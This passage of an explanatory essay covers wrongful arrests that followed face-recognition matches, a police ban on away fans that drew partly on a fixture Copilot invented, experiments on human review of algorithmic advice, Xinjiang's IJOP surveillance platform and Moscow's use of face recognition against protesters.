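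Police then showed the restaurant's manager Dillon's photograph with five others. She picked him and wrote that she was 100% sure, though she had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The investigator put the 93% figure and the manager's choice into his application for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it.

### What the top result is worth

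Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches, each for a different culprit. In 400 of them the culprit is in the gallery, and the software is good enough to rank him first in 90% of those. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Culprit in the gallery | Culprit not in the gallery | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Top result is the culprit | 360 | 0 | 360 |
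| Top result is someone else | 40 | 600 | 640 |

The top result is right 360 times out of 1,000, or 36%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its software finds the culprit 90% of the time when he is in the gallery. An officer who heard that figure and arrested whoever came first would get the wrong person in nearly two cases out of three. Most of the errors happen because the culprit isn't in the gallery, so even if the software never missed anyone who was, the top result would be right only 40% of the time.

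A score threshold helps a lot because it lets the software return no name. Suppose that 90% of the correct top results score above the threshold, but only 5% of the wrong ones do. The force now gets 324 correct names and 32 wrong ones, so 91% of the names are right. But it misses 36 culprits it would have found without the threshold, and 644 searches produce no lead. A detective investigating a serious crime may dislike this trade-off and ask the analyst to look at results below the threshold.

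How useful the threshold is also depends on the quality of the probe images. If they are so blurred that only a third of the correct results clear the threshold, while the same 32 wrong ones still do, the force gets 152 names, of which 120 are correct. The share that are correct falls to 79%.

The size of the gallery matters too. Let *f* be the chance that a stranger's image clears the threshold in a single comparison, and *N* the number of images. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one stranger clears it is

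1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With *f* at one in 100 million, this probability is about 1% for a gallery of a million images and about 32% for one of 38.5 million, the size of FACES in 2022. A threshold that works well for one county's mugshots can therefore often return lookalikes when the same county searches the whole state's driving licences.

Dillon's lawyers explain why a witness picking the software's candidate from a line-up adds much less evidence than it appears to. The software chooses the candidate because he looks like the culprit, and the police then choose the other faces because they look like the candidate. So an innocent candidate will usually be the person in the line-up who looks most like the man the witness remembers.

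In the same example, suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. If they picked an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, they would identify 252 of the 360 right candidates and 64 of the 640 wrong ones, so about 80% of identifications would be correct. A 10% error rate might be realistic for suspects whom police found through a fingerprint or a tip. But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike half the time, they identify 320 of the wrong candidates, and only 44% of identifications are correct. An identification then raises the chance that the suspect is the culprit only from 36% to 44%, while the officer probably believes he has two independent pieces of evidence.

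### The arrests before the courts

Dillon's lawyers argue that the evidence to clear him was already in the file. The manager had called the man in the footage a regular customer, but Dillon lives 300 miles away. The investigator had requested licence plate records, and cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the day of the incident. Dillon had also told him by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a prominent scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the lawsuit, the warrant application mentioned neither the plate records nor the call. The plate search alone would not prove much, since Dillon could have travelled in another car, but a judge who saw all of this evidence would have seen a much weaker case than the 93% figure suggested.

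The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office faces a second complaint of this kind. In *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification*, Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, told Action News Jax that police had extradited him over a car theft he did not commit. He was at work 400 miles away at the time of the theft, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'*, and spent a month in jail in North Carolina and 50 days in jail in Jacksonville. The state attorney dropped the charges in May 2026.

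The best documented case from 2026 is that of Angela Lipps, from Tennessee. A woman had used a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota, where Lipps says she had never been. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case and ran the photograph on the card through their face search software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. They passed the result on to Fargo's detectives. The detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photos of the woman in the bank, their chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

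Because of that assumption, Fargo's detectives treated a search for the face on the card as if it identified the woman at the counter. But a photograph on a fake ID need not show the person carrying it, as the chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented this error, because even a perfect match would only have identified the person whose picture the forger had used.

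Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. According to her lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she differed from the woman in the footage in build, facial features and tattoos. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, but the face search may not account for all of that time, because the authorities there were also dealing with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. She first appeared in court there on 31 October, but the detective on the case did not learn that she was in the state until 5 December, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Her bank records showed her in Tennessee at the time of the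 frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she was released on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car.

Fargo police have changed their account of the case. In an interview that WDAY Radio headlined *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, Zibolski at first said he did not know definitively what part, if any, Lipps had played in the fraud. At a press conference in March 2026, he admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps. He said he had found no sign of "malicious or intentional conduct" and suggested "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He pointed out that the state's attorney's office had reviewed the case. He announced training for his detectives and barred them from using other police departments'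 face searches.

If Zibolski is right, this was negligence, which is much less culpable than deliberate misuse. But West Fargo's detectives had the same lead and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case, which suggests that the care required was not extraordinary.

Lipps sued the city and the detective in September. Her lawyer said nobody had formally retracted the suspicion against her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The city's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the judge to dismiss the $10 million suit for good (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*).

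A federal court in Kentucky has gone further than either of these cases. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a detective in Florence relied on a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

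The detective denies wrongdoing and had claimed *qualified immunity*, a rule that protects American officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith held that the rule doesn't protect him at this stage. The judge did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges, because a judge considering whether to dismiss a case generally takes the plaintiff's version as true. But the ruling weakens a defence that officers elsewhere might have used, that the technology is too new for them to know the rules. According to Osorio, Florence's policy already stated that a face match could not establish identity by itself.

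### How many wrongful arrests are there?

As of July 2026, Dillon's lawyers had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police relied on incorrect face searches. In more than half, a witness picked the software's lookalike from a set of photographs. The lawyers do not name Osorio, so the current total is probably at least 16.

The true number must be higher, but it is hard to say by how much. A case usually becomes known only if the charges collapse, the suspect finds out that police used a face search, and a lawyer or reporter takes an interest. That can take years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021 at the request of officers in Maryland, and her case did not become public until April 2026. Someone who accepted a plea bargain to get out of jail might never appear in the count.

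Sixteen is a tiny number next to all the searches that officers run, so most officers may be discarding bad leads as their rules require. If top results were wrong anywhere near as often as in the invented example, careless arrests would have to be the exception, or many more innocent people would be in jail. But the count doesn't measure how often officers check. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025), Guariglia, of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers routinely ignoring the rules and arresting the likeliest match without investigating first. The foundation wants a complete ban on police use, even of accurate systems, because accuracy doesn't protect people whom police are tracking at protests.

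Better record-keeping would settle part of this argument. If police forces logged each search, whether an officer acted on the result, and what happened to the case, anyone could calculate the share of leads that were wrong and the share of wrong leads that ended in an arrest.

### The football match that never took place

A face search compares real photographs, but a chatbot can give an official evidence of something that never happened. A British police force accepted such evidence in 2025.

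West Midlands Police assessed the risk of a 6 November football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force recommended a ban on away fans to a local safety advisory group, which agreed to it. The police intelligence included an example of an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had made it up, an error AI researchers call a *hallucination*.

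The force did not find this out for months. In January 2026 its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs, "We do not use AI", and said an officer had "basically Googled" for previous matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*. Days later he wrote to correct this, having learned of Copilot's part while preparing material for the police inspectorate. He apologised and said his earlier belief was "honestly held", as The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reported. One check before the ban had missed the mistake, and a direct question from Parliament had then failed to reveal where it came from.

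The inspectorate's preliminary review, which Jacques describes in *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (2026), shows that Copilot was only part of the problem. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector, concluded that the decision rested on two oral briefings to the safety group, and that these were "not materially inaccurate" apart from one discrepancy. The serious errors, including exaggerated statements about the behaviour of Maccabi fans in Amsterdam in 2024, were in a letter and a report that the force also sent. Cooke thought commanders would have had those statements in mind when they settled on a ban. He also criticised the force for poor record-keeping and for talking to the local Jewish community too late.

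Cooke found that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, had influenced the recommendation. That would help explain why the imaginary match went unnoticed. Commanders already thought the fans were dangerous, and the match seemed to confirm it. Looking up the fixture would have taken a minute, but people tend not to check claims that don't surprise them. Guildford had earlier said that an officer searched the football intelligence systems and found nothing before turning to the internet. If that part was accurate, the force already had a good reason to doubt the match.

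The force said that its errors were unintentional and that it had not meant to distort the evidence or discriminate. Nothing in Cooke's preliminary findings contradicts this. The exaggerations about Amsterdam seem to have mattered more than Copilot's error, and banning chatbots would not correct the habit that allowed both.

### Why a second pair of eyes is not enough

In all these cases, somebody was responsible for catching the mistake. A detective and a prosecutor both handled Lipps's file. Agencies often point to such reviewers when critics ask about errors, and some laws now require them. Whether they catch mistakes depends partly on what they can see and do.

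One explanation for their failures is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A precise number makes this worse because it sounds like a laboratory result. An officer who reads "93% match" has no way of knowing how the software arrived at that score, or how often people with that score turn out to be innocent. Dillon recalls the investigator telling him on the phone that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced" it was Dillon. The investigator had compared the faces himself, but only after the software had matched them.

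Often, though, the reviewer lacks the evidence to disagree. In 2014, for example, the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, learned that people were sitting an English test in place of visa applicants. The testing company used voice software to look for the same speaker on different candidates' recordings, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. After human review, the company classed 58% of some 58,000 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, according to the 2019 *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending.

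A flag that falls on 97% of people contains almost no information. Suppose that half of the candidates had cheated, which would be a very high rate of fraud. In a group of 1,000, the software would flag 970, so even if it caught all 500 cheats, it would also flag 470 of the 500 honest candidates. The reviewers then had to separate the two groups almost entirely by listening to strangers' voices. If they upheld 580 flags, at least 80 would be against honest people. These figures depend on the assumed rate of cheating, and nobody knows the real one, which is why the Home Office needed to test the method before acting on it. The National Audit Office found that the ministry lacked the expertise to validate the results and did not at first get an expert opinion on them, but the ministry still began to cancel visas.

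In Michigan, the problem was partly that nobody reviewed many claimants' cases. MiDAS, the state's unemployment system, decided large numbers of fraud cases automatically. Robert Charette reported in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that the state agency later reviewed 22,427 of these cases and found that 93% were wrong. That is higher than the 85% that Malik and colleagues report. Where staff had played some part in the decision, the agency found that 44% of cases were wrong.

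Human involvement may have reduced the errors, but the comparison doesn't show that it halved them. The two groups of cases were probably different to begin with, since software tends to pass the cases that don't fit its rules to employees. A 44% error rate is also terrible for findings of fraud. An employee who sees only the same mismatched records as the computer can't do much better without calling the claimant.

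Reviewers also have reasons to accept a recommendation they doubt. A caseworker who overrules a warning may have to explain herself to a supervisor, and if she is wrong, there will be a record that she ignored the system. If she follows a bad recommendation, she can say she followed procedure. The doctors who depend on NarxCare scores because they fear for their licences are in the same position. Agreeing is also quicker, since it takes a click and disagreeing can mean an afternoon of phone calls.

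Adding more reviewers may not help if each relies on the one before. Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had searched with the right pictures, and a prosecutor then reviewed the detectives' work. The judge who signs a warrant is supposed to be the independent check, but relies only on the detective's summary. In Osorio's case, Judge Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

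### Experiments on human review

Experiments can separate these explanations, at least roughly, because the researcher knows which answers are wrong.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is very hard, even without any pressure to defer. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide whether the person in a photograph appeared in the list, and for adult faces they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many errors. Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated searches. Practice alone does not seem to make people good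 reviewers, though training and selection might.

Knowing the software's answer also biases human reviewers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted ratings toward the earlier verdict. It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task.

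Experiments on public-sector decisions had similar results. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants made a decision using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the study took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits.

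These results suggest that people defer more to whichever answer reaches them first than to computers in particular, which fits poorly with the usual account of automation bias. I would not call automation bias a myth, though, because a survey experiment cannot reproduce an office where the reviewer gets bored after the software has been right all week.

 

It does suggest a cheap improvement, which is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the software's.

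A reviewer's good intentions are not enough to correct a biased system either. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of both systems. A person who sees one recommendation at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern that only shows up across hundreds.

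Human review has worked, to some extent, in at least one public agency. Staff on a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and nobody told the staff which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

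The most likely reason is that the hotline staff had other information. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so a score that made no sense stood out. This fits a broader pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

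A detective comparing two blurred faces has no such advantage over the software, but can easily do better than it by checking where the suspect was that day, as Lipps's lawyer did using her bank records.

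## How states use AI to repress people

Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps could point to evidence that cleared them, such as a distant home or a bank record. A woman whom the police pick out because she prays or has a sister living abroad cannot clear herself this way, because the police have those facts right.

The best documented system for finding people to repress is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. In 2009 Uyghur rioters in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government responded with a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism,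 which grew into mass detention from late 2016. By 2019, credible estimates suggested that its "political education" camps held as many as one million people. Most of the evidence about the platform dates from 2017 to 2019, and the system may have changed since.

State repression that uses AI works in stages. Officials decide whom to target, collect data, link the data to named people, flag some of them and act on the flags. Fear then spreads to people nobody has flagged. AI matters much more at some stages than at others.

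### Inside the police app

Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group, published the main account of how the platform works, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, in May 2019. Officials in Xinjiang used a mobile app to send data to the platform and receive orders from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to *reverse engineer* it (take it apart to learn how it works). The researchers rebuilt dozens of the screens that officers saw, and read the menus and questions in the source code for screens they could not rebuild. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

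The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they saw blank forms and a few mock examples but no real records. The central system remained "largely a black box" to them. They first reported that the app used face recognition from the Chinese company Megvii, but corrected this after Megvii objected and they confirmed that the code did not work. Leaked police records are better evidence of what happened to people than an app's code, which is good evidence of what its designers wanted officers to do.

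### Choosing whom to watch

Officials chose the targets before any software ran. Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so loosely that authorities in Xinjiang could punish people for "abnormal" beards or for giving a baby too religious a name. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. It treated preaching the Quran without permission and donating to mosques as suspicious, but most of its criteria had nothing to do with religion.

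The Chinese Communist Party has monitored people since 1949 through their workplaces, residence registration and secret personal files. Police who depend on officers and informers have too few to watch everyone, so they usually begin with people they already suspect. When police use cameras and databases for much of this work, monitoring another person takes little extra effort, so they can watch everyone and look for grounds for suspicion afterwards. Local governments in Xinjiang told officials to collect data from "everyone in every household".

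### Collecting data and joining it to a name

Human Rights Watch reports that the platform collected some data automatically, from cameras, some with face recognition, and from "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, people walked through "data doors" that copied identifying numbers from their phones without their knowledge. At petrol stations, drivers had to swipe an identity card while a camera read their number plate. The platform also received electricity readings and parcel delivery records.

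Much of the rest had to be done by people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit homes regularly, and from 2016 some had to stay with Muslim families. Officials had to enter each person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation into the app. Amnesty International's *The omnipresent surveillance state* likewise describes homestays and invasive interviews alongside cameras and face scans. One official complained that colleagues worked until their eyes were red.

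The platform then linked the data to each person's national identity number. The party had long wanted to do this. Its paper files worked well when most people stayed in one town and one job, but after the market reforms of 1979 millions moved, and the files fell out of date. A shared number lets police combine a petrol purchase, a phone signal and a checkpoint scan into a record of someone's movements, labelled a "trajectory" in the app. Police can also spot mismatches, such as a man buying petrol for a car registered to someone else.

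Most of this linking is ordinary database work. AI can also connect data to people who haven't shown a card. Face recognition can attach a name to a person in a video, and number plate readers can attach one to a car. An officer watching the video could name only the people he knew.

### What raised a flag

When the platform flagged something as abnormal, it sent an officer an "investigative mission". The table lists some of the lawful behaviour that triggered these missions.

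| Reason for the alert | The officer's task |
|---|---|
| A household used an "unusual" amount of electricity | Find the reason (new appliances, building work, farming) or record that there was "no explanation" |
| A phone, identity card or car went "off-grid" | Find out why it had disappeared from the records |
| Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Question the person or the family, record foreign contacts and, if the traveller was present, check the phone for suspicious content |
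| Someone moved out of the area where they were registered | Establish where they went, why and with whom |
| A relative got a new phone number | Ask why, and collect details of bank accounts, vehicles and family members |

The officer then had to say whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The forms also covered 51 internet tools treated as suspicious, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which hide what someone does online. Using them was not a crime under Chinese law.

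Experts disagree about how much AI went into these flags. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese government documents, described the platform to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgment with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to consist of simple "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating whoever drives a car registered to someone else, but could not tell how far the central computers went beyond such rules. The app supports the simpler description, and the Chinese authorities, who advertised the system as predictive, had reason to exaggerate.

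Simple rules can produce very long lists, particularly when they include relatives. Suppose a rule flags 1% of the residents of a city of a million people, or 10,000. If a second rule adds five close relatives for each of them, and few families overlap, the list grows to nearly 60,000. *The Karakax List* analyses a leaked file on 311 people from one county. The state had interned all 311 at some point, and each was related to someone who had gone abroad and not returned.

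Another leak shows a cruder form of automation. Police in Urumqi forced residents to install a phone app called Jingwang Weishi. It computed a *hash* of each file, a short code that is the same for every exact copy, and checked it against a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" photographs, recordings and videos. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that over nine months of 2017 and 2018, the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found forbidden files on about 1,400 of them, or roughly one in 850.

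About 57% of the thousand or so different files the phone searches found were common religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. But only 12% of the flagged phones held such material, while 42% held something violent or gruesome and 4% held calls for violence. Human Rights Watch could not identify files on nearly half of the flagged phones. Many of these residents may therefore have had a violent or gruesome video, which is very different from planning an attack. The searches covered 1.2 million phones about nine times each, which officers could not have done by hand.

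### From a flag to a camp

In about a week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a secret police bulletin from June 2017. The bulletin was part of the China Cables leak, which the Irish Times covered in *China Cables*.

| What happened | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" centres | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
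| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials had detained, or apparently meant to detain, about 90% of those flagged. They sent 22 people to camps for each person they held on criminal grounds. ICIJ reports that officials could not find some of those flagged, and that others had died and someone else was using their identity cards.

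A spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture lists more than 2,000 detainees and gives individual reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes "Ms. T", whom the platform had flagged for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, down to the second. When researchers called the number, it was answered by Ms. T's sister, who had heard that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

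Human Rights Watch checked the list with Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 names as close relatives, and with two outside experts, who judged the file authentic. Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason in about a tenth of the cases, but accused none of these people of committing or planning violence. About a fifth of them had downloaded or shared forbidden content, and the rest were related to someone who had, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism.

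Officials evaluated people before detaining them, so the system had human review. But neither prosecutors nor courts appear to have taken part, and the detainees had no lawyers. The authorities sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate suspicion of him. Robodebt also made people disprove a computer-generated allegation, but Australians who failed to do so lost money and could eventually go to court.

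An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos or taken part in riots. After their superiors set quotas, he said, they began arresting drunkards, people who argued in the neighbourhood and people they considered lazy, and accusing them of extremism. Later, exhausted by the number of alerts, they asked leading questions and filled in the forms with harmless answers.

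The app also monitored the officers who used it. It logged their location when they submitted a report and scored their performance, so supervisors could check remotely whether they were carrying out orders. Police under a dictator have been able to protect people by doing their jobs badly. Software that monitors the police makes this harder, although this official still managed to submit faked answers.

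Some people who were not in detention still could not move freely. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre. A week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him to stay away from public places, saying "they update the list every day". Another alarm went off at a checkpoint as he came back from a water park, because he had left his city without permission. After that he spent weeks at home.

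### Fear among people nobody flagged

Residents knew that police searched phones, but a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said people were frightened because they could not tell which apps or files counted as unlawful. Many interviewees had stopped saying anything of substance to relatives and neighbours. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told ICIJ that "you don't know when you're not OK," and that the apparent randomness was useful to the state.

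Informers had the same effect in older police states, where people could not tell who was listening. Automated surveillance extends that doubt to moments when nobody else is present, such as when someone opens a file or leaves by the back door. It can also frighten people far more than its abilities warrant. A resident who believes that the cameras understand everything will act as if they do, even if the software only checks who owns a car.

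These accounts show that people were afraid and that some changed what they said, but not how many gave up a protest or stopped praying because of the software, since the camps, checkpoints and house visits would have frightened them anyway. Counting protests before and after the software was introduced would not separate these causes either. Governments also tend to install cameras where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison between cities could make cameras seem to cause unrest. A convincing study would need to compare similar places that got cameras at different times for reasons unrelated to politics.

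### The Chinese government's reply

China's government called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres whose trainees enjoyed full personal freedom. The embassy also said thousands of terrorist incidents had occurred between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years after the government took its measures.

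The denial of the camps is not credible. Experts who examined the leaked documents judged them genuine. Under the manual for the centres, staff must double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes. The UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province* reports that the UN human rights office found "serious human rights violations" in the region in 2022.

The claim about terrorism is harder to judge because the government controls information about violence in Xinjiang. Even if attacks did stop, nobody could say how much the software contributed, since the state was also filling the region with police and locking up a large part of the population.

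An article in China Daily, a state newspaper, replies to one of the government's critics by defending surveillance in Xinjiang more generally. It says that governments everywhere use big data and that the region's measures do not target any ethnic group. The second claim is partly consistent with Human Rights Watch's findings that the platform collected data on everyone and that most of its criteria did not mention ethnicity or religion. But the list from Aksu is hard to reconcile with even-handed enforcement. About 80% of residents in the area it came from are Uyghur, so if officials had detained people regardless of ethnicity, roughly 400 of the 2,000 people listed should have come from other groups. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list was Uyghur.

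### Face recognition after a protest

Xinjiang's system needed hundreds of thousands of officials, but a city with enough cameras needs far fewer to use face recognition against protesters. Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017, about 175,000 by September 2020 and more than 220,000 in 2022. These figures come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the first judgment by an international court on the use of face recognition against a peaceful protester.

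On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist charged with repeatedly breaking protest rules. The figure's banner said Kotov faced up to five years in prison. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel that did not name him, and identified him in less than two days. A week after his protest, police arrested him at a metro station. He said they told him that the face recognition cameras had found him.

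Russians may protest alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court ruled that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283 at the time).

The European court first had to decide whether the police had used face recognition. Police reports did not mention it, and Russian law did not require the police to record its use. The judges inferred that it had been used because the identification was fast and nobody offered another explanation for the speed, and because the government did not deny using it. When asked for the legal basis, the government had cited a decree on cameras that identify "target persons" in the metro.

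The court unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It called the measures "particularly intrusive" and held that live face recognition requires the highest level of justification. The police had used it for a minor offence in which nobody blocked traffic, damaged property or got hurt. The data also revealed his political opinions. Russian law did not limit whom the police could search for this way, or for which offences.

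The judges expressly did not decide whether police may ever use face recognition. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as potentially allowing it if a country has detailed rules and adequate safeguards against arbitrary use. Russia is unlikely to change its practice. It left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and had stopped communicating with the court some months earlier.

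Police have long filmed demonstrations, but to catch protesters they had to recognise them in the film or arrest them on the spot, so a large crowd protected most of the people in it. With face recognition, police can let a march end peacefully and detain participants later. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, counted 219 delayed detentions in 2018, usually one or two per event, and says they became widespread in 2020. Police took people from workplaces, university classes and trains. OVD-Info inferred that police used face recognition from the number of unknown people they identified and from officers' remarks.

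The authorities also benefit from delaying charges. They had up to a year to charge someone under the usual protest law, so a person who had marched once could spend months not knowing whether they would be charged. They could also time the hearings so that several small offences became a "repeated" violation, which carried much heavier penalties. Kotov faced this charge. Moscow police have also reportedly arrested people whom the cameras recognised on their way to a protest, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*.

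The court said that using face recognition in this way "could have a chilling effect" on expression and assembly, but it cited no figures for how many people stayed at home as a result. OVD-Info's count does not include them either, because it covers arrests.

### What makes a use authoritarian?

The British charity Privacy International proposed a term for such practices in its survey *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’*, published in October 2026. The term describes what a government does with a technology, regardless of how the government came to power. The chapter on face recognition uses Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the United Kingdom as its country examples. It devotes more pages to the United Kingdom, a democracy, than to the others combined. The chapter on spyware covers Poland, Greece and the American immigration agency ICE, along with Egypt and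 Saudi Arabia.

Privacy International's summary, *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, defines authoritarian use by its results. A use qualifies if it systematically undermines democratic principles, erodes the rule of law, exerts significant social and political control, or normalises surveillance of people and their communities, particularly those already at risk. The summary also says states expand these technologies "with the purpose of exerting control", but the definition does not require proof of that purpose.

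The Moscow metro arrests meet this definition easily. A harder case is a police force hunting a violent offender. Suppose that a man at a large march stabs a bystander, and a camera gets a clear picture of his face. Police could use face recognition to look for him in at least three ways:

- They could compare his picture with a gallery of mugshots. Nobody else at the march has their face analysed.
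- They could search all the footage of the march to see where he went. The software then analyses every face in it, but need not put a name to any of them except his.
- They could put him on a watch list and set up live cameras at the next march, in case he returns. The software then scans everyone who attends.

The mugshot search doesn't fit any part of the definition, but the live cameras arguably do, because they get marchers used to having their faces scanned, even though the police are looking for only one man and have an excellent reason to do so. The UN human rights office makes a similar distinction. In 2020 guidance that the European Court of Human Rights quotes, it says police should use existing recordings of an assembly only to identify people suspected of serious crimes, and should never use face recognition to identify peaceful participants. It allows new recording only if there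 are concrete signs of serious crime.

This account defines deliberate misuse by its purpose, so none of the three searches would count while the police want only the attacker. The live cameras would count as soon as the police added the march's organisers to the watch list to intimidate them. Judging by purpose seems fairer to the officers involved, but marchers cannot see who is on the list. In Russia, even a judge could not establish from the file that police had used face recognition. Privacy International's broader definition can be applied without knowing what the police intended, which makes it more useful for deciding which deployments to investigate. But a careful search for a violent man can also meet that definition, so it is less useful for deciding who is guilty.

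### When errors matter to a repressive government

A benefits agency that wrongly accuses thousands of people has failed at its task, but a government that wants to frighten a population may partly achieve its aim by making the same mistake. When police detain someone, the neighbours become more careful whether or not that person did anything. If officers have a quota, a mistaken arrest counts towards it as much as a correct one. Where no court hears complaints, the victim suffers nearly all the harm from the error.

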